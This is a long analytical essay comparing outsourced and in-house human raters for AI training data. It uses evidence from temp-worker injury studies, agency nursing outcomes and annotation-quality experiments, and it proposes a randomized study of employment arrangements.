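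| Type of work | Ohio, if temps worked fewer hours | Ohio, if temps earned less per hour | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work | 2.42 | 1.14 | 2.01 |
| Agriculture | 6.31 | 3.12 | 5.25 |
| Warehousing | 2.24 | 1.58 | 0.82 |
| Office work | 2.25 | 1.30 | No higher than 1 |

The states define the categories somewhat differently, and Ohio counts only injuries with at least eight lost days. Even so, the last row complicates the analogy, because office work is the closest category in either dataset to rating chatbot answers, and the two states' results conflict. Ohio's clerical temps had more injuries on either assumption about pay, while Washington's office temps did not. The overall ratio of about two mostly reflects factory work, which produced 59 percent of the temps' claims in Ohio, so it is weak evidence about data workers.

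### What injured workers told Foley

Claim rates cannot show why temps get hurt, so Foley's team telephoned people who had recently filed claims. The team interviewed 194 temps and 266 permanent workers, chosen to be similar to the temps in type of work, age, sex and time in the job. Foley also adjusted the comparisons for ethnicity, education and income.

The interviews do not support the common explanation that companies give temps the most dangerous tasks. Temps reported less exposure than other workers to almost all of the ten hazards on the list, and the differences were statistically significant for falls, dust, crowding and biological hazards. However, Foley cautions that a newcomer may not recognize a hazard, and nobody inspected the workplaces.

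Temps seemed less prepared than permanent workers. Only 43 percent said the host company, where they worked, had asked about their experience with the tasks, while 65 percent of permanent workers said their employer had asked. Three-quarters of temps received safety training from the host only at the start or not at all, compared with 45 percent of permanent workers.

These gaps look smaller on closer analysis. When Foley counted temps as screened if either the agency or the host had asked about their experience, the share rose to 58 percent, and the remaining difference from permanent workers could easily be due to chance. After adjustment, temps were no more likely than permanent workers to call their training inadequate. They also reported closer supervision.

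Temps clearly had less control over their schedules than permanent workers did. Sixty-two percent of temps had none, against 51 percent of permanent workers. The difference in control over tasks was less clear, although Foley's abstract lists "task control" among the protections that temps lacked. Temps were about as likely as permanent workers to end up doing different tasks from the ones they had started with. Most of the temps whose tasks changed felt unable to refuse, and about half said their agency did not know about the change.

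### Four proposed causes

Other research gives good support to short tenure as an explanation for temps' higher injury rates. A Canadian study that Foley cites found that workers in their first month with an employer were four times as likely to have a lost-workday claim as workers with more than a year, after adjusting for age, sex and occupation. Suppose, for illustration, that all newcomers, temporary or permanent, have four times everyone else's risk, and that newcomers account for a third of temps' hours but only a twentieth of permanent workers' hours. Temps would then have about 1.7 times the injury rate of permanent workers, even if agency contracts themselves added no risk. The claim rates from Ohio and Washington cannot rule this out, because neither study adjusted them for tenure.

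The effects of limited training are hard to separate from those of being new to a job, since new workers have had less time to be trained. Foley's team addressed this by matching the workers they interviewed on tenure, though they struggled to find enough permanent workers who had been hurt in their first two or three weeks. A more serious limit is that everyone interviewed had been injured. The interviews show that injured temps received training less often than injured permanent workers, but not that more training would have prevented the injuries.

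Split responsibility is particular to agency work. In Illinois, Forst and Bonney explain, the agency pays for the injury insurance but the host company controls the workplace. When a temp gets hurt, the host's premiums do not rise, and the law shields the host from a lawsuit. Agency staff told the researchers that some hosts would not fix a hazard even after an injury. In a survey of 98 Chicago-area temps that Forst and Bonney also describe, several did not know whether to report a danger to the agency or the host.

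Fear of refusing work has the least evidence behind it. *Occupational Health and Safety Surveillance of Temporary Help Supply Workers* (Foley, Rappin and colleagues, 2013) reported preliminary results from the Washington interviews, in which temps felt less able than permanent workers to refuse tasks they considered unsafe. The 2017 paper does not repeat the comparison, though it notes that a temp who raises a concern risks losing the assignment or getting a reputation as "difficult". Fear could also distort the injury figures. Nearly half of American agency temps would prefer a traditional job, and some may hide minor injuries in the hope of getting one. The true gap would then be wider than the claims suggest, but studies disagree about whether temps underreport injuries more than other workers do.

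Both states' figures account for type of work, so the concentration of temps in factories does not explain the gap. Neither study could separate the effects of newness, training, split responsibility and fear, because these tend to affect the same person at the same time. A better test would compare agency temps with short-term workers whom the host hires directly, and hospitals offer something close to that comparison.

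### Raters at GlobalLogic and other vendors

Data workers describe something like each of these causes. The main American evidence is the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity and a Guardian article, *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025), based on interviews with 10 current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a vendor that rates AI outputs for Google.

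Workers in the survey were generally less new to their jobs than temps are. The median respondent had been with the same employer for a year, and 21 percent had stayed for more than three. But even raters who have been at a company for a long time can be new to a task. One GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she had become good at judging a model's accuracy and tone before her tasks changed without warning. She now does different work each day and uses little of what she learned. Another had been through five projects since spring 2024, and said that guidelines sometimes changed too fast for raters to apply them consistently.

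Thirty-six percent of survey respondents called their training ineffective, and 15 percent called it highly effective. Only 13 percent said they had been adequately trained for every task they received. Over half of the independent contractors were not paid for training time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with data workers on four continents, reports that training at the platform Outlier was also mostly unpaid.

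Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in fall 2024, had less than a week of training before starting work on Google's AI products. One day she had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. Until that December, raters on Gemini, Google's chatbot, could skip questions outside their expertise. Google then told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the expertise they lacked. Whether this change lowers accuracy depends on what happens to the notes.

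The survey's lack of a comparison group limits it more than its size does. It covers only outsourced workers, so it cannot show that a developer's own employees are better trained. In Foley's study, a quarter of the permanent workers had never received any safety training either, so someone who interviewed only the temps might have blamed the agencies for a problem that many permanent workers shared.

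Time pressure is much more prominent in data work than in the injury studies. A rater who joined GlobalLogic in early 2024 told Bansal that after six months her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, and she began to doubt the quality of her work. Jackson-Artis was first told that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". More than half of the survey respondents with a time target thought it was often too short to do the task accurately.

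Some of this pressure seems to come from outsourcing itself. A worker at Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, remembered the man in charge of Google's rating projects telling raters at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because "we don't have this project yet". Unlike an internal team, a vendor has to bid for work, which gives it a reason to promise speed. But internal teams have deadlines too, and Google could presumably set the same timer for its own staff.

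Pay rules can also reward the wrong result. A former Outlier worker described projects that gave people two hours to make a model misbehave and paid them nothing if they failed. A worker running out of time has a reason to report a trivial fault as a real one.

Google disputes how much the ratings matter. It told the Guardian that they are one of many aggregated data points and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a careless rating does not directly change Gemini, but it would still mislead Google about how well Gemini works, which is a different kind of oversight failure.

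Responsibility is also split in data work, but the incentives are reversed. GlobalLogic hires some raters directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, so three companies can stand between a rater and a decision about the model. In Illinois, the host employer controls the hazard but avoids the cost of the injury. Bad labels make a developer's own product worse, so it has a stronger reason than a warehouse owner to fix the problem, if it notices. The vendor sets the pace and trains the raters, and may lose nothing if the developer never discovers the bad labels.

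Raters have reason to fear losing work. GlobalLogic's rating workforce grew to almost 2,000 and then shrank to about 1,500 through repeated layoffs in 2025. In the survey, 31 percent of respondents had been suspended from work at some point, most without pay. A Digitive worker with post-traumatic stress disorder said she kept quiet about the effects of disturbing content because she could lose her job at any moment. But fear is not universal, as more than 60 percent of respondents sometimes skipped tasks or escalated them because the time allowed was too short.

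Raters also face pressure from each other. When two GlobalLogic raters disagreed, they met to agree on an answer. One worker said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. A permanent employee could do the same to a colleague, so this problem comes from the method of checking and probably not from the contract.

### Who a mistake hurts

Data work therefore looks fairly similar to temp work, but the incentives differ because mistakes have very different consequences. A temp who misjudges a machine may lose a finger, whereas a rater who approves a false statement about chemotherapy loses nothing, though a stranger may be hurt months later.

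The injury figures might understate the problem for raters. Temps get hurt more often even though being careful protects them from injury. Raters lack that incentive, so their care depends on pay, checking and conscience. Conscience does seem to matter. Jackson-Artis, for example, pictured a person sitting in a car after a diagnosis, searching for the words she was editing. But a rater who takes twice as long over such a question may earn half as much per hour.

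The difference could also make the injury figures irrelevant. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 54 percent of the temps' claims in Ohio, and raters face no comparable hazard. A moment's inattention around unfamiliar machinery can injure a worker, whereas a rater usually has time to reread an answer, unless the task is timed too tightly. Wrong labels may also go unnoticed, unlike injuries, so researchers would have to find the mistakes before they could tell whether outsourced raters make more of them.

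Better comparisons would involve temporary or contract workers whose mistakes harm other people. Petrochemical plants offer one, since a bad repair can kill people who had no part in it. In October 1989, an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers while a contractor's crew was doing maintenance. The US government then commissioned a study of contract labor in the industry. James Rebitzer, an economist who analyzed its survey data, argued that plant owners avoided training and supervising contract workers partly because doing so might make them the workers' legal employer. He found that training and supervision by contractors did less to prevent accidents than training and supervision by plant owners.

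That research supports the idea of split responsibility, but the accidents it counted were still mostly injuries to the contract workers themselves. Its legal point may apply more directly to AI development. A developer that closely trains and supervises a vendor's raters looks more like their employer, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity want large technology companies to accept joint liability as employers. A developer that hopes to avoid this liability could have a reason to give less training and supervision to the raters whose judgment it relies on.

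### Agency nurses and their patients

Nursing is the closest comparison that has good data. An agency nurse makes judgments in an unfamiliar organization, and a patient suffers if those judgments are wrong. Agency nurses are licensed professionals, so they are more like the pharmacists and lawyers on expert marketplaces than like crowdworkers.

The early results went against the insecurity view. In 2007, Linda Aiken and colleagues compared temporary and permanent hospital nurses in the United States, using a national survey and surveys of nurses in Pennsylvania. The two groups had similar qualifications. Hospitals that used more temporary nurses had poorer quality of care, but their poor working conditions explained the association. The study measured quality by nurses' own perceptions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Supplemental nurse staffing in hospitals and quality of care* (2011), a summary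 on a US government patient-safety site.

A larger study by Aiken and colleagues measured deaths, combining surveys of 40,356 nurses with patient records from 665 hospitals in four states. At first, hospitals with more agency nurses seemed to have more deaths, but ECRI's *Poor Work Environments, Not Use of Supplemental RNs, Increases Mortality* (2013) reports that the researchers concluded the hospitals' working environments were the cause. The staffing industry has used such findings, and its trade body, the American Staffing Association, says in *Benefit of Supplemental Nursing* that it has "engaged with Aiken" to help deliver research its members need. That is a reason to look for confirmation from other researchers. *Quality outcomes of hospital supplemental nurse staffing* (2012) also found no significant effect of temporary nurses on deaths, medication errors, falls, pressure ulcers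 or patients' satisfaction, but it is not independent confirmation because Aiken was one of its authors.

Other research suggests that the amount of temporary staffing matters. In data from 286 hospital units, temporary nurses made no difference to safety when they worked less than 15 percent of nursing hours, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Use of temporary nurses and nurse and patient safety outcomes*. Above that level, patients fell more often and nurses had more injuries. This is directly relevant to the analogy because harm to workers and patients rose together. However, it is only one study, and poor ward management could cause both kinds of harm.

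The best evidence of harm comes from England. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission*, linked 626,313 admissions at four hospital groups to the nursing rosters for each day of a patient's stay. They adjusted for how ill each patient was and for differences between wards, and estimated the effect of temporary staff separately from that of having too few nurses. For every 10 percent increase in the share of registered nurses' hours that temporary staff worked, the risk of death within 30 days rose by 2.3 percent.

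That is far smaller than the doubling of injury claims among Washington's temps. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since most patients who die in a hospital would have died regardless of who was on the ward. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a twofold gap in injuries implies a similar gap in the quality of judgment.

Griffiths and colleagues could also compare temporary staff who had an outside employer with those who did not, which the injury studies could not do. English hospitals get temporary nursing staff from outside agencies and from their own "banks", pools of temporary staff whom the hospital employs directly. Among registered nurses, the increase in risk was the same for both, which suggests that the risk came from being temporary and that having an outside employer added nothing. Among nursing assistants, who have less training, the increase was about 2 percent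 for bank staff and 4 percent for agency staff, although the margins of error overlap. An outside employer may matter more for people without a professional license, who include most crowdworkers and many vendor employees.

Pappa, Giga and colleagues (2026) doubt that any of these studies can establish cause. Their review, *Temporary Nurse Staffing in the Context of Nursing Shortages*, covered 26 studies and found mixed results on patient safety. Hospitals call in temporary nurses when they are already short of staff or their patients are unusually sick, and either condition could harm patients even if all the nurses were permanent. AI companies may create the same difficulty for researchers if they send vendors work that their own staff find tedious or have no time for.

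The review attributed the worse results to temporary nurses often lacking local knowledge, such as how the records system works or whom to call when a patient deteriorates. It did not conclude that they are less competent. Two wards with the same share of temporary hours can therefore have quite different results if one keeps bringing back the same people and the other gets new ones every week. For a developer, this would mean that a vendor's team with a year on one project could be safer than new employees, and that hiring raters directly for three-month stints would solve little.

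Griffiths and colleagues also estimated from the English data that covering a shortage of registered nurses with temporary ones would cut the risk of death by 4.1 percent, and covering it with permanent ones would cut it by 7.7 percent. Outsourced raters might likewise do worse than employees but still be much better than having no one read a model's answers. But unlike a hospital, which has to staff tonight's shift with whoever is available, a developer can usually delay a release until its raters have learned the job.

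## Annotation quality under different employment arrangements

The English hospital data made it possible to separate temporary status from having an outside employer. Annotation researchers can rarely isolate the employment arrangement in this way. They have found large differences in quality between groups of workers, but the groups usually differ in skill, training, pay or supervision as well as in contract. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to employment arrangements. The clearest comparison of a developer's own employees with outside workers comes from Microsoft, where selection, training and close oversight were associated with most of the difference in accuracy.

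### Annotation companies and Mechanical Turk

The largest test of annotation companies against a crowd platform used video frames from keyhole bowel surgery. Workers had to trace every surgical instrument in a frame, a task called segmentation. Rädsch and colleagues gave the same frames to four annotation companies and to Mechanical Turk, and collected 57,648 segmented images from 216 company annotators and 708 crowdworkers. The companies also had 34 quality-assurance workers, who reviewed each image and corrected it before delivery.

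The researchers wrote three sets of instructions. The shortest had 168 words, the second had 446 words and included written examples of good and bad work, and the third had 961 words and added pictures. Each annotator saw only one set. A software company included the tasks among its normal projects, so the annotation companies were unlikely to know that anyone was studying them. Crowdworkers needed a 98 percent approval rate and more than 5,000 completed tasks, a higher bar than researchers usually set.

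Rädsch and colleagues counted spam, meaning deliberately bad work submitted for payment, by having an engineer check every image. They also counted severe errors, where an annotator missed an instrument or marked one that was not there. They measured the accuracy of the tracing with the Dice score, which is twice the area that the annotator's shape shares with the correct shape, divided by the sum of the two areas. If both shapes cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the score is 0.8. A second score measured how closely the edges matched.

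About 20 percent of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, while none of the companies' images were. The share of images without severe errors was also more than twice as high at each company as on Mechanical Turk. Spam explains only part of that gap, since removing a fifth of the Mechanical Turk images would raise the share without severe errors by a quarter at most. The companies charged between 24.5 and 81.5 percent of what the same images cost on Mechanical Turk, even though they paid a second group of workers to check them.

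The quality-assurance checks added little. When the checkers had only the shortest instructions, they did not substantially improve the annotations. With either of the longer sets, the median Dice score did not change at two companies and rose by less than 2 percent at the other two. The checkers removed a few severe errors but left most of them. Giving annotators better instructions helped far more than checking their work. Checking was most useful for difficult images, such as those with dark, overlapping or partly hidden instruments. More expensive companies were no better at checking.

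One likely reason is that the checkers had the same instructions as the annotators, so an omission in the instructions would mislead both. The researchers also refused to answer the companies' questions about the instructions, to avoid giving any of them an advantage. A team leader on an ordinary project could ask the client what to do with a half-hidden instrument, so the study may understate what a company can achieve.

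The instructions result supports the management view, but the gap between the companies and the crowd could support either view. Company annotators worked in shared offices, in small teams under an experienced colleague, and knew that someone would look at every image. They also had jobs, while the crowdworkers were paid by the piece, so the gap could also reflect job insecurity. All four companies had passed a check of their working conditions, so the study doesn't show how a badly run vendor would have done. It also included only outsourced workers, so it can't show whether a hospital's or developer's own staff would have traced the instruments better.

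### Microsoft's employees and its crowd

Search companies have long paid people to judge whether a web page is a good result for a query. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) summarizes what Microsoft learned from using different kinds of labelers for its search engine, Bing. Some were full-time employees, mostly scientists and engineers who worked on measuring search quality. The best crowdworkers had been recruited and trained for this kind of problem and were closely supervised. Typical crowdworkers went through quality control but had minimal training.

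| Labeler | Accuracy compared with typical crowd | Labels in the same time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 24% higher | One-hundredth as many | 8 times as much |
| Best crowdworkers | 19% higher | One-fifteenth as many | 5 times as much |
| Typical crowdworkers | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | 10 times as many | One-twentieth as much |

The best crowdworkers closed about four-fifths of the accuracy gap between the typical crowd and the employees. The employees were only about 4 percent more accurate than the best crowdworkers and cost 60 percent more. Even that 4 percent may come from the employees' expertise in the subject rather than their employment status. On the other hand, scientists who label pages only occasionally might be less practiced at it, or more bored by it, than people who do it for a living.

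These figures summarize experience at one company and have no margins of error. The paper warns that they depend on "our particular resources, contracts, training, and other details". Unlike in most annotation studies, the correct answers came mainly from people who had made the searches themselves and judged the results when they needed them. Some were Microsoft employees and contractors, and others were members of the public. The comparison is therefore a better measure of accuracy than agreement with an expert would be, though the employees may have had a slight advantage in guessing what their colleagues wanted.

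An older experiment that the paper cites found a similar benefit from supervision. Participants judged again whether 120 documents were relevant to a topic, and their agreement with the original labels was measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Crowdworkers scored between 0.24 and 0.52, while workers in a controlled laboratory scored 0.58. Two groups of trained assessors in another study scored 0.52 against each other, so the laboratory workers' score was probably close to the highest anyone could achieve.

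### Professional translators and amateurs

Machine translation research produced the longest-running argument about who should judge a computer's language, though most of it concerns systems that are now obsolete. In 2018, researchers claimed that a system had matched human translators, based on ratings by "bilingual crowd workers". *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) pointed out that the researchers had not reported the raters' linguistic expertise or how often the raters agreed, and repeated the evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual people who had no translation qualifications.

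*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a 2017 study of 11 languages in which crowdworkers rated machine translations higher than professionals did for every language pair. When asked to edit the translations, the crowdworkers corrected very little. The 2017 study suggested that amateurs miss subtle differences between translations and tend to accept sentences that would be hard to fix. If crowdworkers share these tendencies, their errors would be correlated.

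*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) tested both the raters and the rating method. Professional translators used a detailed framework to mark individual errors in Chinese–English and English–German translations. Crowd workers' ratings had a low correlation with theirs and ranked the competing systems quite differently. Many automatic scoring programs did better than the crowd. The method also mattered, because professionals using the framework found a large gap between human and machine translations that neither the crowd nor professionals using simpler ratings found. A developer that hired experts but gave them a five-point scale could therefore have gained little from their skill.

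These studies compare raters by skill level, not by employer. Many professional translators are freelancers, so the better raters may have had contracts as loose as the crowdworkers'. Studies in other fields do not consistently find that crowdworkers do worse. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) cites research from 2008 and 2014 in which crowdworkers produced language data similar in quality to experts'. Rädsch and colleagues cite a 2016 study of airways in chest scans in which up to 67.8 percent of the annotations from Mechanical Turk were unusable. Such different results suggest that the task and its setup matter at least as much as the platform.

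The nearest recent evidence on chatbot ratings comes from Meta. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) recruited native speakers of 47 language varieties to score chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, and how well they fit local culture and facts. The annotators passed screening tests and worked from detailed rubrics. The researchers also trained one or two experts for each language, who gave the annotators feedback and produced reference scores for some of the answers.

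The annotators' agreement across 81,014 annotations was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier dataset in 10 languages had reached 0.54. So a large, scattered workforce can apply a rubric consistently, even to something as hard to define as tone. But the experts had more training than the annotators and also coached them, so the project cannot isolate the effect of a difference in contract. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a developer's employees with its contractors on ratings of language models.

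### Clear rules and a bonus

Nobody has varied the employment contract itself, so the next best evidence comes from varying the conditions that usually come with it. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) varied instructions and pay. They randomly assigned 307 people recruited on Prolific to six groups and asked each person to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for a wheelchair user.

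A third of the annotators got full rules, which required an entrance to have no steps except a doorstep of up to two centimeters, and any ramp to have a handrail. Another third got incomplete rules that left out the height limit and the handrail. The last third got only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help. Within each third, some annotators got only base pay of £4.50, and others could also earn a £3 bonus by being right on eight of ten answers that the researchers picked at random.

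Annotators with full rules were right 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for those with incomplete rules and 74.9 percent for those with the general standard. Full rules therefore reduced mistakes by about 43 percent compared with the standard. The bonus raised average accuracy only from 78.2 to 80.1 percent. Its effect was statistically significant only among people with the full rules, whose accuracy reached 86.7 percent with the bonus. The bonus seems to have made people more careful, but this helped little if they didn't know what to look for.

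Rules were also a cheaper improvement than the bonus. Compared with the standard, rules added 15 percent to the time people spent on each image, while the bonus added 27 percent to the time and up to two-thirds to the pay. This comparison leaves out the cost of writing the rules, but a developer pays that once and can spread it over millions of images.

The size of the effect should be treated with caution because the researchers used the full rules to decide which answers were correct. An annotator given the general standard might reasonably have called a gentle ramp without a handrail accessible, and the study would have counted that as a mistake. Laux and colleagues reply that they took the rules from German building codes, where varied interpretations are unwelcome. In commercial annotation, too, the client's guidelines usually define the right answer. The rules helped most with entrances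 that had a barrier, where errors would do the most harm, and raised accuracy there from 60 to 76 percent.

The experiment provides less evidence about employment. All the participants were crowdworkers doing a job that took under five minutes, and Laux and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could differ for in-house or permanently employed annotators. A single £3 bonus is also very different from a secure wage, because it may reward attention during one task but gives annotators no reason to learn a client's product over a year. The modest effect of the bonus is therefore only weak evidence against the view that low pay lowers annotation quality.

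### When annotators disagree with the expert

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, asked 109 American workers on Mechanical Turk to label tweets directed at seven public figures. Each worker first marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then sorted another 15 into types of hate speech. The workers also filled in questionnaires about personality, moral identity and attitudes to women. Because no official standard determines whether a tweet is hateful, the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with labels that two of them had drafted and a legal expert had finalized.

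In the first round, left-leaning workers agreed with the experts on 70.3 percent of tweets, right-leaning workers on 62.6 percent and centrists on 57.5 percent. But the experts had marked 90 of the 140 tweets as not hateful, so a worker who marked every tweet as not hateful would have scored about 64 percent. Left-leaning workers also flagged fewer tweets than right-leaning workers did, which would have helped their scores. The workers agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15.

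Women in the study flagged 42 percent of the tweets in the first round and men flagged 31 percent, while the experts flagged 36 percent. Women were no more accurate than men by the study's measure. But the tweets were possible abuse of women, and a woman who felt threatened by one was not obviously mistaken. Hettiachchi and colleagues say that their expert labels are not the same as the truth.

The researchers also interviewed nine other crowdworkers while they labeled tweets. Most put the client's instructions ahead of their own opinions, because a client who disliked an answer could refuse to pay. One said that being subjective was "a big no-no for me on MTurk". Another felt that his years on the platform gave him enough standing to keep his own view, and he assumed that clients were paying for his experience. One interview is weak evidence, and he had the same contract as the others, but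 his account fits the insecurity view because the worker with the least to fear was the most willing to report what he thought.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) found the same pressure in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation. They describe workers, especially in poorer countries, who suppress their own cultural knowledge and guess what the client wants because they fear losing payment. They argue that this makes datasets look cleaner than they are, and that majority voting then removes most of the honest disagreement that is left. In one experiment they cover, researchers trained a model to predict whether different "juries" of annotators would judge online comments to be toxic. Changing who was on the jury changed 14 percent of the decisions.

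Agreement with an expert is an especially poor way to compare employment arrangements, because the expert usually works for the buyer. Suppose that 60 percent of a chatbot's users find an answer condescending, 40 percent find it helpful, and the developer's expert finds it condescending. Ten employees with a similar background to the expert might all call the answer condescending and score 100 percent. Ten contractors who reflect the range of users would split six to four and score 60 percent, even though their labels match the users' views and the employees' labels miss the users who found the answer helpful. A study that scores everyone against one expert cannot detect this benefit of variety, which the outsider view describes.

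This does not mean that every disagreement is valuable. *Data Annotation as Measurement* distinguishes five reasons why a label may be wrong or disputed, each with a different remedy:

- **Error.** The annotator did not follow the instructions, and may need feedback or retraining.
- **Ambiguity.** The instructions do not settle the case, so the client should rewrite them.
- **Impossibility.** The item lacks the necessary information, as when a photograph is too blurred to read.
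- **Subjectivity.** The answer depends on people's values or beliefs.
- **Identity.** The wrong kind of annotator did the work, as when an AI system fills in a survey of human preferences.

Managers who treat all disagreements between annotators as error may reject and refuse to pay large numbers of workers, which does not fix an ambiguous question. Managers can help distinguish opinion from carelessness by showing people the same item again some weeks later. A person with a settled opinion will probably give the same answer, while one who was clicking at random often will not. Few researchers do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported such a test. In one older search study, assessors gave a document the same label the second time in only 52 percent of cases.

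### Two contractor programs with close supervision

Some contractor programs are far more careful than the typical crowd platform. OpenAI's contractors for WebGPT, its web-browsing model, mostly had at least an undergraduate degree. They first had to pass a manually checked trial, and they worked from a 17-page manual. They spent an average of ten minutes comparing each pair of answers and could check the model's claims against the citations it supplied. Ten minutes is still short for a difficult question on an unfamiliar subject, but it is much longer than the 15 seconds or so that Hettiachchi's crowdworkers spent on a tweet.

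A more fully documented program produced a dataset about modern slavery. Australian law requires large companies to report each year on what they are doing about forced labor in their supply chains, but the reports are often vague. *AIMS.AU* (Bora, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which is meant for training models to find the sentences that contain the required information. The researchers hired an annotation company under a contract that included clauses on fair pay and proper management of the annotators.

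The researchers trained the annotators with 20 reports that they had labeled themselves, held question-and-answer sessions, and gave feedback on practice work. The annotators began with simple questions, such as whether someone had signed the report. During that phase, the researchers reviewed ten randomly chosen reports every week and sent back corrections. For the harder questions, two annotators independently read each of 4,657 reports. If their answers differed too much, a third person revised them. The project took more than a year and a half.

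Bora and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of sentences that both annotators had marked by the number that at least one had marked. If each marked ten sentences, eight of them the same, the score would be 8 out of 12, or 0.67. The average was 0.73, but it fell to 0.53 for the question about what companies were doing to reduce risks, where vague promises are hard to tell from real measures.

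The team's own experts also labeled 100 reports, discussing difficult cases until they agreed. They found more mistakes in the hired annotators' labels, mostly relevant sentences that the annotators had missed. To compensate, Bora and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if either annotator had marked it. If each annotator independently misses a fifth of the relevant sentences, both will miss only one in 25, but this method does not help when both miss the same sentences for the same reason.

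The labels were still good enough to be useful. A small language model trained on them scored 0.72 out of 1 against the experts' labels, while GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 that was given only written instructions, scored 0.60. This is good evidence that outsourced annotators can do demanding work when the client spends a lot of its own time on them, but not that they match employees, because the experts knew the law better, talked to each other and could take as long as they needed.

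### An experiment that would isolate the contract

The table shows what else differed between the groups in the main studies. In the last two studies, every worker had the same kind of contract.

| Study | Groups compared | Differences besides the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Rädsch and colleagues | Company annotators and crowdworkers | Selection, supervision, workplace, form of pay, and a second worker's corrections |
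| *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* | Employees, best crowdworkers and typical crowdworkers | Specialist knowledge, training, oversight, cost and speed |
| *Experts, Errors, and Context* | Professional translators and crowdworkers | Translation skill and rating method |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Trained experts and other annotators | Training and role, since the experts coached the others |
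| Bora and colleagues | The research team's experts and company annotators | Legal knowledge, time and discussion |
| Laux and colleagues | Six random groups of crowdworkers | Instructions and bonus |
| Hettiachchi and colleagues | Crowdworkers with different traits | Politics, gender, personality and attitudes |

Pooling older datasets would not solve the problem. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found that many did not properly report who did the annotation or how. They judged quality management subpar in 30 percent of the studies they assessed. They also note that few researchers have measured how much each method of quality management helps.

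A developer could run the missing experiment the next time it needs raters. It would advertise one job, explain that a lottery will decide who the employer is, and hire only people who accept either result. Half would join the developer and half an annotation company. Both halves would get the same pay, training, guidelines, software, time limits and checks, and would rate the same chatbot answers for at least six months. If the developer also used the lottery to assign three-month or permanent contracts within each half, it could separate the effect of an outside employer from that of a temporary job. The outsourced half should be a vendor's employees rather than independent contractors, because supervising contractors this closely carries legal risk.

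The people who score the results should not know who employs each rater. They could measure accuracy with questions that have checkable answers, coverage with planted faults of many kinds, and the stability of raters' opinions with repeated items. To test escalation, the developer could plant a dangerous answer that the rating criteria don't cover, then see who reports it and how far the report gets. The developer would also have to track who quits, since one arrangement might look better only because its weakest raters had left.

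The experiment would not need to be very large. If raters' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, then by the usual rule of thumb about 64 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 400 in each group, still well within the size of the workforce that GlobalLogic assembled for Google. The groups would have to be larger if raters worked in teams, because a good or bad team leader can affect the whole team's results.

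Keeping conditions equal would show the effect of the contract alone, but in practice outsourcing also changes pay, training and access to the people who wrote the guidelines, and the lead-firm argument is mostly about those changes. The developer should therefore include a third group, employed by a vendor that runs the project as it usually would. If only that group did worse, the developer could keep the vendor and improve the raters' conditions. If the outsourced raters did worse even under equal conditions, the developer would have a reason to hire raters itself.

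## Whether developers can detect and correct poor work

The management view assumes that developers can usually detect and correct poor work. Their ability to do so depends partly on whether raters make mistakes independently, and partly on whether anyone can tell careful work from careless work that looks the same.

### Three annotators and one AI tool

The simplest protection against mistakes is to ask several annotators the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each annotator is right 80 percent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. With three annotators, all three will be right 51.2 percent of the time (0.8³) and exactly two will be right 38.4 percent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority will be right 89.6 percent of the time. With five annotators, the majority will be right 94.2 percent of the time.

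Now suppose all three workers paste the question into the same AI tool, which is also right 80 percent of the time. They always agree, but the majority is still right only 80 percent of the time, so the developer has paid for three judgments and received the equivalent of one. The majority is no more accurate if only two of the workers use the tool, because their identical votes always win.

When annotators copy the tool only some of the time, majority voting loses only part of its benefit. If each of five annotators has a one-in-three chance of copying the tool on any given question, the majority is right 89.7 percent of the time, about as often as with three independent annotators.

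*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula for groups of AI models, and it works equally well for people. If *N* voters are each right with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the average correlation between any two of them being right, the share of voters who are right has this variance:

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Adding voters shrinks the variance toward zero if *ρ* is zero, but if *ρ* is positive, the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.25, a hundred annotators reduce the variance only as much as about 3.9 independent ones would, and no number of annotators can reduce it more than four independent ones would.

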